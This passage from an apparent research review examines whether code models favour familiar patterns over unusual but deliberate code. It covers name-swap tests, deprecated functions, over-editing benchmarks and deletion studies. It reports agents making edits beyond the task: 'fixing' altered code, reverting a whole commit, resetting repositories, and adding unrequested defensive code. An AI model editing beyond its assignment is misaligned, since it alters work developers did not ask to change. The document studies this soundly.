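The models rarely managed this. Dinh and colleagues tested two CodeGen models and two models from InCoder, another open family, on 1,896 altered programs. Depending on the model, 41 to 55 percent of completions passed the tests with the original code, but only 0.5 to 3.1 percent passed with the changed operator. The models did better when they had no partial solution, with 4 to 9 percent passing. Real mistakes from programming contests had a similar effect, lowering the pass rate from 24–38 percent to 1–4 percent.

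When the researchers examined the better CodeGen model's failures, they found that its common completions had not changed in 90 percent of the altered programs. It continued as if the operator were the usual one. They suspect that it either overlooked small changes or defaulted to common patterns from its training. This looks like the second link of the claim, in which the familiar solution outweighs the code in the prompt. But the prompt also included a problem description that called for the usual behaviour, so the model had conflicting evidence about what the programmer wanted. The models were also small and dated from 2022, which makes the experiment a poor guide to current agents.

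### Why completion results don't carry over to editing

A completion model can only add text, so it could not change `-=` back to `+=`, however low a probability it assigned to `-=`. An editing agent could make that change, which would be correct here. If the programmer had deliberately stored the balance with its sign reversed, the same edit would be an overcorrection.

Continuing a bug and "fixing" deliberate code are therefore opposite errors. A model that follows its context closely would tend to continue bugs but leave deliberate code alone, so a high rate of one error can't be used to estimate the rate of the other.

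Some evidence suggests that existing code holds models back from changing it. In *Executing as You Generate* (2026), models repairing failed programs on three collections of data-processing tasks fixed 2.1 to 44.3 percentage points more errors when they saw only the code up to the failure than when they saw the whole program. The paper suggests that the complete program anchors the model to the program's flawed logic. Models show the opposite tendency when the prompt asks about errors. In *RepoDebug* (2025), models asked whether code contained a mistake tended to report more mistakes than there were.

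Dinh and colleagues also tried letting a model rewrite earlier code, which is closer to what an agent does. For every token, they measured the gap between its probability and that of the model's most likely token. They treated the line with the largest gap as the probable bug, in effect assuming that rare code is suspect, and had InCoder rewrite it before CodeGen completed the program.

This raised the larger CodeGen model's pass rate from 3.1 to 24.9 percent on the programs with a changed operator, but lowered it from 54.9 to 49.6 percent on the correct originals. The damage depended heavily on how large a gap they required before rewriting anything. For correct code from the programming contests, a threshold of 0.9 reduced the pass rate only from 37.8 to 37.0 percent, but a threshold of 0.3 cut it to 14.6 percent. The lower threshold also didn't repair more of the faulty programs.

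A high threshold protects ordinary correct code because few of its tokens are that surprising. It would protect a deliberate construct much less, because the model may assign a probability close to 1 to a different token.

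## Experiments in which unusual code is correct and common code is wrong

In the bank-balance problem, it was unclear what the programmer wanted. A cleaner test includes a statement in the prompt that makes the familiar code plainly wrong. If a model still favours the familiar code, it is giving too little weight to evidence in the prompt, as the second link of the claim predicts.

### Swapping two names

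Python allows a program to reassign its built-in functions. This line exchanges two of them:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

From then on, `print(x)` returns the length of `x`, and `len(x)` displays `x` on the screen. Suppose the file continues like this:

```python
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The usual way to finish the function is `print(len(x))`. Because the first line of the file swaps `print` and `len`, that code displays `x` and then crashes when it tries to take the length of `None`. The correct line is `len(print(x))`, which looks wrong to anyone who missed the swap.

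Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 problems of this kind from functions collected from 559 GitHub repositories. They kept only functions that had a written description and used at least two built-in functions. Above each function, they added a line that swapped two of the built-ins it used. This made the original body wrong and the same body with the two names exchanged correct.

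In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model the swap line, the function's first line and its description, then calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the two bodies, without having it write any code. The probability of a body is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives `print` a probability of 0.6 as the first word and `len` a probability of 0.8 after it, but gives `len` 0.05 as the first word and `print` 0.1 after that. The products are 0.48 for the wrong body and 0.005 for the right one, so if the remaining tokens have the same probabilities in both, the wrong body is 96 times as probable.

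Every model scored this way assigned a higher probability to the wrong body every time. Accuracy was therefore zero, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Larger models generally did no better, and in some families they did worse. In the original GPT-3 family, the preference for the wrong body grew with each step up in size, from 0.35 billion to 175 billion weights. Meta's OPT models showed a similar but less regular trend, while the CodeGen models performed about the same at every size. The larger of OpenAI's two Codex models did better than the smaller, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

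In two comparisons, models did worse after further training. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations and on outputs that people had approved, did worse than GPT-3. That fits the third link of the claim, but this post-training did not reward passing tests and does not closely resemble how developers now train coding agents. The CodeGen models with extra training on Python also did worse than the multi-language versions they came from. The extra training on ordinary Python may have led them to assign an even lower probability to unusual Python.

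The most useful result for the claim is in an appendix, where Miceli-Barone and colleagues repeated the test on the original GPT-3 models using functions from libraries or the projects themselves instead of Python's built-ins. The models still preferred the wrong body, but less strongly. Such functions are generally less common in public code than `len` or `print`, so a bias towards common patterns would produce this weaker preference. But they also differ from built-ins in other ways, and the researchers didn't match the two kinds of function for difficulty.

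The swap line could have affected the models' predictions even though their accuracy was zero. If a model gave the wrong body 10,000 times the probability of the correct one without the line, and 96 times with it, the line would have had a large effect, but the model would still have failed. Comparing the probabilities of the same two bodies with and without the swap would show how large the effect was.

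When asked to complete `print_len`, ChatGPT wrote the usual line, `print(len(x))`. When asked what the first line of the file did, it correctly explained that calling `len` would now run `print` and calling `print` would run `len`. It still answered that `print(len(x))` was right, even after the researchers asked it to think step by step. In another trial, a GPT-3.5 model was given two finished functions that accounted for a swap, and it still wrote the third in the usual way. These are single examples, but the first suggests that misunderstanding was not the whole problem, because ChatGPT stated the rule correctly and then failed to apply it.

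All of this is now history. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and most of them answered without any reasoning first.

### Retests with written reasoning

Chat models often don't provide their probabilities, so the researchers also ran a second version of the test, in which they showed each chat model both complete programs, in both orders, and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two years later, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) gave the same test to newer models in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*. They also tried prompting the models to reason before answering.

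| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.35% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | under 4% | not reported |
| Two early Claude models | 10 to 18% | not reported |
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.65% | 1.90% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 2.80% | 14.35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 94.0% (a tenth of the test) |

A model that couldn't tell the two programs apart would be right about half the time, so a score near zero, such as 2 percent, means the model can tell them apart very well but nearly always picks the wrong one.

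Asking the models to reason barely changed gpt-4o-mini's score and raised gpt-4.1-nano's to 14 percent, still much worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was right 94 percent of the time. It was tested on roughly 100 functions, so the uncertainty is about five percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain its lead over the two small models. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also did much better than those two.

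Some language models can override the preference for familiar code when the evidence is in the prompt and they work through the consequences. The reasoning itself may not be what made the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 is also larger and stronger than the two small models. Testing the model it was built from, without the reasoning training, would separate the two explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may also have seen the problems during training, since they had been public since 2023, but gpt-4o-mini could have seen them too, and it scored under 2 percent.

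Reasoning does not help in every task. Miceli Barone and colleagues also asked the two small models whether changes to Python projects contained a security fix. When the models reasoned before answering, gpt-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82.4 to 73.6 percent and gpt-4.1-nano's from 83.2 to 78.7 percent. The researchers suspect that free-form reasoning gave the models more opportunities to abandon a correct first answer. A coding agent that reasons about an odd line might work out why it is there, but it might also find a fault that doesn't exist.

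The swap test also directs the model to the relevant code, because the model must choose the correct one of two programs that differ in two names. A developer who asks an agent to add a log line to a file doesn't ask whether the rest of the code is correct, and the agent may reason only about the log line.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

No public study appears to have repeated the name swap on models from 2026, but two related studies tested newer models by changing the meaning of operators instead.

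In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on a small C-like language. The prompt contained the language's complete formal rules, and one version of those rules swapped the meanings of `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, and several other pairs. The models had to predict the final value of each variable in a program. In the human-written programs, the researchers replaced meaningful variable names with random strings so that the models couldn't infer a variable's purpose from a name like `maxIter`.

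The best accuracy under the ordinary rules was about 90 percent. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. When the models had to record every step of a program's execution, most got none right and the best got 35 percent right.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier task. The model only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, and to name the broken rule if there was one. When `n` is zero, `i / n` is an error under the ordinary rules. Under rules that exchange the meanings of `/` and `*`, `i / n` is a harmless multiplication and `i * n` fails. A model that relies on the usual meanings would therefore report an error in `i / n` and miss the one in `i * n`. The open coding models in this study did especially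 badly when the rules changed.

Both groups of researchers conclude that models rely on what they learned in pretraining. A control used by Marinov and colleagues complicates that conclusion. In a third version of the language, they replaced the familiar operators with symbols that have no established meaning in programming, such as a star for addition. They report especially poor performance in this version too, even though the model has no usual meaning to override. Some of the difficulty probably comes from applying any unfamiliar set of rules, which is a different problem from favouring common code. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. The median length was 19 lines in the set written by people and 786 in a set produced by a program generator.

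### Functions that the prompt says are gone

A more realistic conflict arises when a library changes after a model has been trained. The model learned a function that has since been removed, and the developer says in the prompt that it is gone. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *That's Deprecated!* with three small Llama 3 models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

The researchers first asked the model to solve a short Python problem and noted which functions and operators it used. They then gave it the same problem but told it that one of these had been removed from the language. Sometimes they also named a replacement that worked identically, with `new_` in front of the old name. The table shows how often the model's new solution still used the removed function or operator.

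| Statement added to the prompt | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 95% | 84% | 83% |
| Function removed, replacement named | 87% | 80% | 66% |
| Operator removed | 95% | 92% | 89% |

The models mostly continued as before. They followed the statement least when it concerned an operator, which is understandable because a programmer would also doubt that Python had removed the plus operator. In the second row, the largest model used both the old function and its replacement in 14 percent of its solutions, and all of those solutions were incorrect.

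Here the larger models followed the prompt more often, the reverse of the trend in the original GPT-3 family. Bae and colleagues' conclusion that larger models stick more closely to what they have learned applies to their experiments with factual questions, not those with code. They also suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good. When a replacement was named, the share of all solutions that followed the statement and passed the tests fell from 11 to 4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model, but stayed at 14 percent for the largest model.

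The factual questions offer some evidence that knowledge common in training is harder to override. When a prompt contained a false statement about a country's capital, the largest model kept its original answer 99 percent of the time. When the false statement was about the winner of an Olympic event, the model did so only 9 percent of the time. Capitals appear far more often in ordinary text than Olympic results do. The researchers didn't run the equivalent comparison for code, between very common and rare functions.

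They also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Probes trained on the coding prompts reached 100 percent accuracy in many layers. But half of those prompts contained a conflicting statement and half a true one, so the probes may have detected the statement itself rather than which source the model was about to rely on. In a harder test, they trained probes on the factual questions and applied them to code. In the largest model, accuracy reached 80.65 percent in one layer but stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing in most others. In one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 28 percent. Picking the best of dozens of layers makes the result look stronger than it is, and the evidence for a general internal signal of conflict is weak.

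Changing the model's behaviour was harder than detecting the conflict. The researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to push it toward its own knowledge, or subtracted them to push it toward the prompt. When they derived those numbers from the factual questions and applied them to code, the push succeeded in 12.6 percent of cases with the largest model. The abstract presents this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate and lists no baseline. Pushing toward the model's own knowledge worked 25 percent of the time. Pushing toward the prompt, which a developer would need to do to make an agent respect unusual code, worked 9 percent of the time.

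These are small models from one family, and they answered without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's result on the name swap suggests that current agents may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the removed-function test with them.

### Errors on request

A model with an overwhelming preference for familiar, correct code should struggle to write wrong code even when asked. The game in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game* tests this, although Miceli Barone and colleagues designed it for training. One copy of a model, the generator, receives a working Python program and has to write a similar one that behaves differently on at least one input. The prompt asks for a difference that is hard to find. The generator also has to supply an input that exposes the difference, which the researchers check by running both programs. A second copy, the evaluator, sees the two programs and tries to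 find such an input itself.

The researchers measured the difficulty of each pair by letting the evaluator try ten times:

`difficulty = 10 × (1 − correct attempts / 10)`

A pair that the evaluator solves in four attempts out of ten has a difficulty of 6. At first, most of the generator's changes were so easy to find that the evaluator always found them. The researchers then trained gpt-4o-mini for seven rounds, emphasising examples that the evaluator had failed to solve at least half the time. After that, an untrained evaluator still solved 76 percent of the pairs built from programs used in training and 88 percent of those built from new ones.

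The generator usually inserted its errors in code that handles unusual cases. In one example, a function finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The original resets its running total to zero whenever the total becomes negative. The generator deleted the line that does this, so the function mishandled lists with negative numbers.

The model could write errors when explicitly asked, without being trained to do so, although it needed training to write good hidden ones. This suggests that clear instructions can overcome much of any prior the model has towards the familiar correct program. Asking for a typical student's mistake would be a weaker test, because typical mistakes are common in public code.

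The game doesn't cover cases where the file already contains an error that the developer wants to keep, as in an exercise for students or a test of how a program handles bad input. In those cases, the model would have to recognise the error, understand that it is intentional and edit around it.

### Agents in rewritten repositories

The experiments so far used short prompts. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested agents in whole repositories after rewriting part of the code into an equivalent but less usual form. One of their 14 kinds of change looks like this:

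```python
if ready:              # original
if not not (ready):    # rewritten
```

Others turned a `for` loop into a longer `while` loop, wrapped a block in a condition that is always true, or inserted code that never runs. To check that the code still behaved the same way, the researchers applied each kind of change throughout three projects and ran the projects' own tests. Every test gave the same result as before.

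The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. Each model ran in two *scaffolds*, the software that gives an agent its tools. The mini-SWE agent scaffold offers only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can delegate work to other agents. The tasks were 54 real issues from the standard collections SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each issue, every agent made 20 attempts in the original repository and one in each of 20 rewritten versions. A typical rewrite changed about 7 percent of the lines.

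The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and collection, but most declines were small, and the average drop across all 16 was only about two percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in six combinations. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by 0.2 points in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other.

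On SWE-bench Verified, even successful attempts cost 4 to 23 percent more in the rewritten repositories.

These results count against the strong claim that unusual code regularly causes an agent to fail. They don't show how much of the small decline came from rarity, because some of the changes added decoys, such as unused text containing keywords from the issue. Decoys can waste an agent's time even when they are written in a common form, and in one run they misled Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched for the relevant file.

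The agents' treatment of the odd code is closer to the original complaint. Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs in detail. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 was working on the web browser qutebrowser, noticed the altered code and "fixed" it in several places, including by simplifying conditions that were always true. In another run on the same project, MiniMax M2.5 looked through the commit history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the changes, and reverted them all before writing its patch. When a repository contained too many decoys, agents reset it so often that the researchers had to limit the number of decoys. On another project, though, Claude Opus 4.5 read altered code repeatedly without remarking on it.

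The clean-ups were over-editing, since the issue hadn't asked for them. But they weren't clear cases of overcorrection, because the altered code had no purpose. `not not (ready)` adds nothing to `ready`, and a careful programmer might simplify it. MiniMax also checked the history, which was a sensible way to find out whether the code was intentional. If it had been, the check might have turned up a commit message explaining why. The researchers chose many of the 20 runs because the altered code had probably interfered, so we can't use them to estimate how common these behaviours are.

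### Choosing code and leaving it alone

Apart from those 20 runs, the experiments measure whether a model can write unusual code, choose it or predict what it does. They don't measure how often an agent changes an unusual but correct line when its task gives it no reason to change it.

A model could have either ability without the other. It might always prefer `print(len(x))` when shown both versions but still leave `len(print(x))` alone in an existing file, because copying a line doesn't require understanding it. Another model might choose correctly when asked, then rewrite the same line during an unrelated task because nothing prompted it to think about the swap.

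The name-swap problems could easily be turned into an editing test. Each file would contain the swap line and the correct, odd-looking body, and researchers would ask the agent to add a log message. They would count how often the agent restored the usual names or deleted the swap line. Doing only one of these would break the function. They would then compare that count with the number of needless changes the agent made to the same functions without a swap. Rewritten repositories could serve the same purpose if their odd code had a reason to exist, such as the timing protection in `same_tag`, and if researchers counted how much of it remained when the agent finished.

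## Experiments that measure how much models change when they edit

Unlike a completion test, an editing task lets a model leave existing lines alone. Several groups have measured how much models change when they have that choice, and their studies show that models often change more than the task needs. The studies contain much less evidence on whether the extra changes make unusual code more like common patterns.

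### One wrong token

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with solutions and tests, and broke each in one or two places, for example by reversing a comparison or shifting an index by one. Because they inserted the bugs themselves, they knew the exact minimal patch for each function. Half of the functions needed only one token changed, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

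They measured the distance `d` between two versions of a function by counting the tokens inserted, deleted or substituted and dividing by the length of the longer version. If C is the broken function, G the correct repair and M the model's repair, the surplus is:

`excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)`

Suppose a function has 102 tokens, the median in this collection, and needs one of them changed. The model changes it and also adds 25 tokens. Then `d(M, C)` is 26/127, or 0.205, and `d(G, C)` is 1/102, or 0.010, so the excess is 0.195. The researchers tested 50 settings, running many of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The average excess across these settings was also 0.195, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

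Some repairs went far beyond that average. One function had an off-by-one error on a single line. To fix it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The minimal patch passed the same five tests without these additions. When 20 models each repaired the function five times, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60 among those that passed every time.

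The table shows some of the models without extended reasoning. The last two columns give the results when the prompt included a preservation instruction.

| Model | Passed | Excess | Passed, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 0.080 |
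| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

GPT-5.5's excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, which also repaired more of the functions. A learned preference for common patterns is a poor explanation for such a large gap, because both models almost certainly learned from much of the same public code, although the companies don't disclose their training data. The figures for OpenAI's models also rose from 0.310 for GPT-4.1 to 0.397 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, then fell to 0.299 for GPT-5.5. Public code cannot have changed that quickly, so differences in post-training seem a more likely cause.

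Misunderstanding doesn't explain the excess well either. Among the kinds of bug that led to the most over-editing, models repaired errors in slice bounds (the start and end points of a section of a list) most often, with 87 percent passing. Yet these errors also led to the largest excess, 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models take such a bug as a sign of wider problems, such as a missing check on the input, and then treat the rest of the function as unreliable.

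### What the extra code does

To find out what the excess consisted of, the researchers had GPT-5.5 categorise the 530 passing repairs from five models where it was at least 0.5. A repair could belong to several categories.

| Kind of extra change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive code | 64.2% | Adds JSON parsing and checks for non-finite numbers |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replaces a simple count with explicit dictionaries and loops |
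| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writes one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Extra features | 23.6% | Adds lines, labels and a legend to a plot |
| Fallback data | 3.2% | Adds a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

A model may be an unreliable judge of over-editing, but two checks broadly support the results. Five models from different companies labelled a sample of 500 repairs and mostly agreed, although they agreed less on changed outputs. A human annotator examined 100 repairs with a high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found needless edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and could not decide on the other four.

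Defensive code usually adds to a function without replacing anything rare, so it fits the explanation that training rewards robust-looking solutions. The rewritten data flow is harder to interpret, because nobody recorded how common the old and new versions were. A model that solves a task from scratch will probably write the solution in its usual way, which could replace unusual original code.

The JSON example matches the claim most closely. A program measured processor use and wrote each measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the inserted bugs, but it also changed the program to collect all the measurements and write them as a single array, which is probably the more familiar format. The original format has the advantage that earlier records survive if the program stops halfway. Both versions passed the tests. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a category, and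 nothing indicates whether the original programmer had that advantage in mind.

The categories describe small substitutions poorly. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195 passing repairs, 65 percent of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1 fit none of them. A model that swapped one rare expression for a common one in a function of ordinary length would fall into this group. The researchers also removed comments before comparing versions, so deleting a comment that explained an odd line would not have increased the excess.

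None of the 400 functions contained code that the researchers had made odd on purpose and wanted the model to keep. The inserted bug was probably the strangest thing in many of them, so a model that tended to change unusual code would often have changed the right part. To test the claim with this benchmark, researchers would need to insert the same bug into a common and a rare version of each function.

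### A few more words in the prompt

The standard prompt ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" may itself invite additions, because a programmer could reasonably take it to mean that something is missing. The version with the preservation instruction kept this wording and added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

The excess fell in all 50 settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. In the earlier example, that is like adding about 16 surplus tokens instead of 25. The share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points, with increases in 40 of the 50 settings. The instruction also reduced the added cognitive complexity, a score that increases with branches and nesting, by 27 percent.

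Firmer wording reduced the excess further when Zhu and colleagues tested several prompts on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The excess was 0.123 with the standard prompt, 0.074 with the usual preservation instruction, 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when they allowed only three changed lines. The model repaired about as many functions with each prompt. Most of its excess was therefore avoidable, and an unclear request explains much of it. A three-line limit protects a deliberate construct less, since a model can replace one rare line with a common one and stay within the limit.

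Extended reasoning had mixed effects. With the standard prompt, it slightly reduced excess editing for most of the models compared but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5, it barely changed the amount of excess code, but added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02. With the preservation instruction, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 slightly worse. In the name-swap experiment, the one model trained to reason at length mostly overcame its bias towards familiar code. If the same bias caused most over-editing, reasoning would probably have reduced over-editing more than it did.

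Increasing model size did not consistently reduce the excess either. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger ones generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion weights to 0.127 at 32 billion.

### When another model wrote the code

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the pull towards common patterns. It examined whether a model changes more when the existing code follows somebody else's habits. The researchers collected changes to functions in open-source projects written in the programming language Rust. Five models wrote versions of each original function from a description and the surrounding code, and only versions that passed the project's tests counted. Each model then received every version, including its own, and had to make the change that the project's developers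 had made.

Some tasks need more editing than others, so the researchers scored each edit from 0 to 1, where 0 is the smallest edit that any of the five models made to that piece of code and 1 is the largest. If the five edits changed 100, 120, 150, 200 and 300 characters, the 150-character edit would score 50/200, or 0.25. A low score for a model editing its own code therefore means that it changed the code less than the other models did. The scores include edits that failed the tests.

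| Editing model | Score on its own code | Scores on the other models' code | Smaller on its own code | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 1 of 4 | 0 |

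The four models with publicly available weights edited their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, and seven of those differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 tests, but only about three of the seven would survive a strict correction for multiple tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, showed no such pattern. The researchers leave open whether it adapts better to code written by others or its own habits happen to be close to those of the other four.

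The natural explanation is that models edit code toward their own conventions. Each model had to write out the whole function again, so following its conventions would change the code wherever they differed from the existing text. When Olmo3 7B was given a function written by Qwen3.5, it renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`, which had nothing to do with the request. This is a mild form of the second link in the claim, that what a model learned in training outweighs the code in front of it.

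Another possible explanation is that a model may understand its own code better and so need fewer changes. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. Each model succeeded in writing a different set of functions, which left 549 pieces of code by Qwen3.5 for this comparison but only 68 by Olmo3 7B, and the smaller set may contain easier tasks. Scoring each edit against the other models' edits corrects for some of that difference, but perhaps not all. A more direct test would check whether an edited function ends up closer to the editing model's own version. Zhong and colleagues already have the data for this test where both models managed to write the function.

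Even if the pull is real, the experiment does not show that it is toward common public code. The effect depends on the models having different habits. If they all had the habits of the average public programmer, they would write similar code, and it would matter little which of them had written the original. Some of their habits may come from post-training, or from training text that other models wrote. The variable name is a small example, since `tmp_dir` is probably more common in public code than `td`.

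The study also gave the models no human-written code to edit. The researchers discarded any version that overlapped with the developer's original by more than half, in case a model had memorised it. To test the claim, they would need to include human code that varies in how common it is, and check whether models edit the rare code more even when it is as similar to the code they write themselves as the common code is.

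Asking for small edits did not solve the problem here. The researchers gave Olmo3 7B a stricter prompt, telling it to leave names, control flow and error handling alone where possible. Its score fell slightly on code from three of the five models and rose on code from the other two, including its own. Zhu and colleagues found an improvement in every setting, but they tested many more models, mostly larger ones, on repairs to short Python functions. Olmo3 7B completed few of the Rust tasks whatever the prompt, so it may have failed to follow the stricter instructions partly because it lacked the ability. Both groups then tried to reduce the surplus through training.

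### A month numbered 13

A study of software repair contains a much clearer case of overcorrection. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues collected 200 regressions, which are bugs that appear when a change breaks something that used to work. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and several older or more specialised repair tools.

One bug came from cron-utils, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs. Its rules for the Quartz scheduler allow ranges that wrap around, so 20–10 in the seconds field means 20 to 59, then 0 to 10. A developer had added a strict check to five fields, which made the library reject such ranges. The correct repair was to remove the check from every one except the year.

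The same code deliberately used the limits `(1, 32)` for days of the month and `(1, 13)` for months of the year, because the library also had to accept step values as large as the field's full span. The OpenAI models consistently mistook these limits for the bug and changed them to `(1, 31)` and `(1, 12)`. A few of their patches did remove the strict check, but all of those also changed the limits, which broke the handling of step values.

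Here a model treated a deliberate construct as an error and replaced it with the usual form, as the claim predicts. But this is weak evidence that the cause was how common that form is in training code. A limit of 13 months would look suspicious to anyone who knows the calendar, even if they had never read any public code. The model also had information that something was broken and that the failure involved ranges, which made the limits an obvious place to look. A neutral task in the same file, such as adding a log message, would help separate these explanations.

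The specialised tools in the study provide a little evidence against the idea that bug-fix commits cause overcorrection. RepairLLaMA is a language model further trained on a large collection of bug fixes. Nine of its ten patches for this bug compiled, and none was correct. But the patches only reordered some calls and marked some required fields as optional, leaving the deliberate limits unchanged. If training on fixes were the main source of overcorrection, RepairLLaMA should have been especially likely to change those limits. A single bug isn't enough to settle this, and the models differ in many other ways.

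Ho and colleagues also examined 59 of GPT-4o's failures on the wider collection. They attributed 44 percent of these to GPT-4o misidentifying the cause of the bug, which led it to change the wrong code or apply the wrong fix. Such a mistake can lead to overcorrection, as it did with the limits in cron-utils, but it can also lead a model to change ordinary code.

GPT-4o repaired 24 of the 200 bugs without the project's history, and 39 when the researchers showed it the change that had introduced each bug and the accompanying message. In one case, GPT-4o found the right repair either way, but without the history it also altered similar-looking code unrelated to the failure. The history could also mislead it. In a library that reads ZIP files, a recent check skipped too many entries, and GPT-4o proposed removing the check entirely. The developers had added the check to prevent a different error,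 so they narrowed it instead.

### Old code kept behind new checks

In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) mostly found that models delete too little, whereas one might expect them to delete too much if they readily removed whatever looked wrong. They compared patches from five models, all using the same scaffold, with the developers' own patches for real issues in SWE-bench Verified. They focused on 197 issues that all five models had solved and where the developer had deleted at least one line.

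On an average issue, the models removed between 65.2 and 71.7 percent of the lines that the developer had removed. They were seldom looking in the wrong file. They edited the right file for more than 92 percent of the required deletions, but removed the exact line in at most 52 percent of cases. (This last figure is lower because it counts every line equally, so issues with many deletions weigh more.)

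Models often put a condition around existing code instead of deleting it. The researchers used another model to classify the patches and found this pattern in 494 of the 1,703 that passed, or 29.0 percent. The new condition typically handles the case in the bug report and leaves the old code to run for everything else. Of these patches, 61 percent were larger than the developer's patch.

Such a patch may be a legitimate alternative, so the researchers also examined 34 issues where the developer had removed a clearly identifiable piece of code. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made 136 attempts to fix them. Of these attempts, 63.2 percent passed the original tests, but only 41.9 percent passed when the researchers also required that the old code be gone. They caution that removing the code may not have been the only valid repair.

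These results count against a simple version of the claim, in which models replace any code that looks wrong. They are weaker evidence about deliberate constructs, because the developers had removed this code as faulty or obsolete, and much of it may have looked ordinary. A model that tends to keep such code might still change unusual code that was written deliberately.

Nor does keeping every line always preserve what the lines are for. Suppose an agent leaves the timing-safe loop in `same_tag` intact but puts a shortcut above it:

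```python
if a == b:
    return True
```

The patch deletes nothing, and the function still returns the right answers. But the ordinary comparison now runs first, which brings back the timing leak. The patch would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only deleted lines.

The overlap in deleted lines bears more directly on the complaint. On the 197 solved issues in the same data, the developer had also deleted only 66 to 74 percent of the lines that the models deleted. On an average issue, then, roughly a quarter to a third of a model's deletions affected code that the developer had left in place. Some of these lines belong to valid alternative repairs, and a reworded line also counts as a deletion. Nobody checked whether the lines were unusual. Researchers could compare their entropy, which Ray and colleagues measured for buggy lines, with the entropy of nearby lines that the models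 kept. They could then measure whether the replacements were more predictable.

Newer models may also keep old code less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a second test from 200 real changes that only deleted code, and asked 12 models to make them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 79 percent right, and the weakest got 18 percent. GPT-4.1 failed 128 of the tasks, and in 114 of those it left in some of the code it should have deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 52, but in 32 of those it deleted everything it should have and then made an unwanted change, usually by deleting more code.

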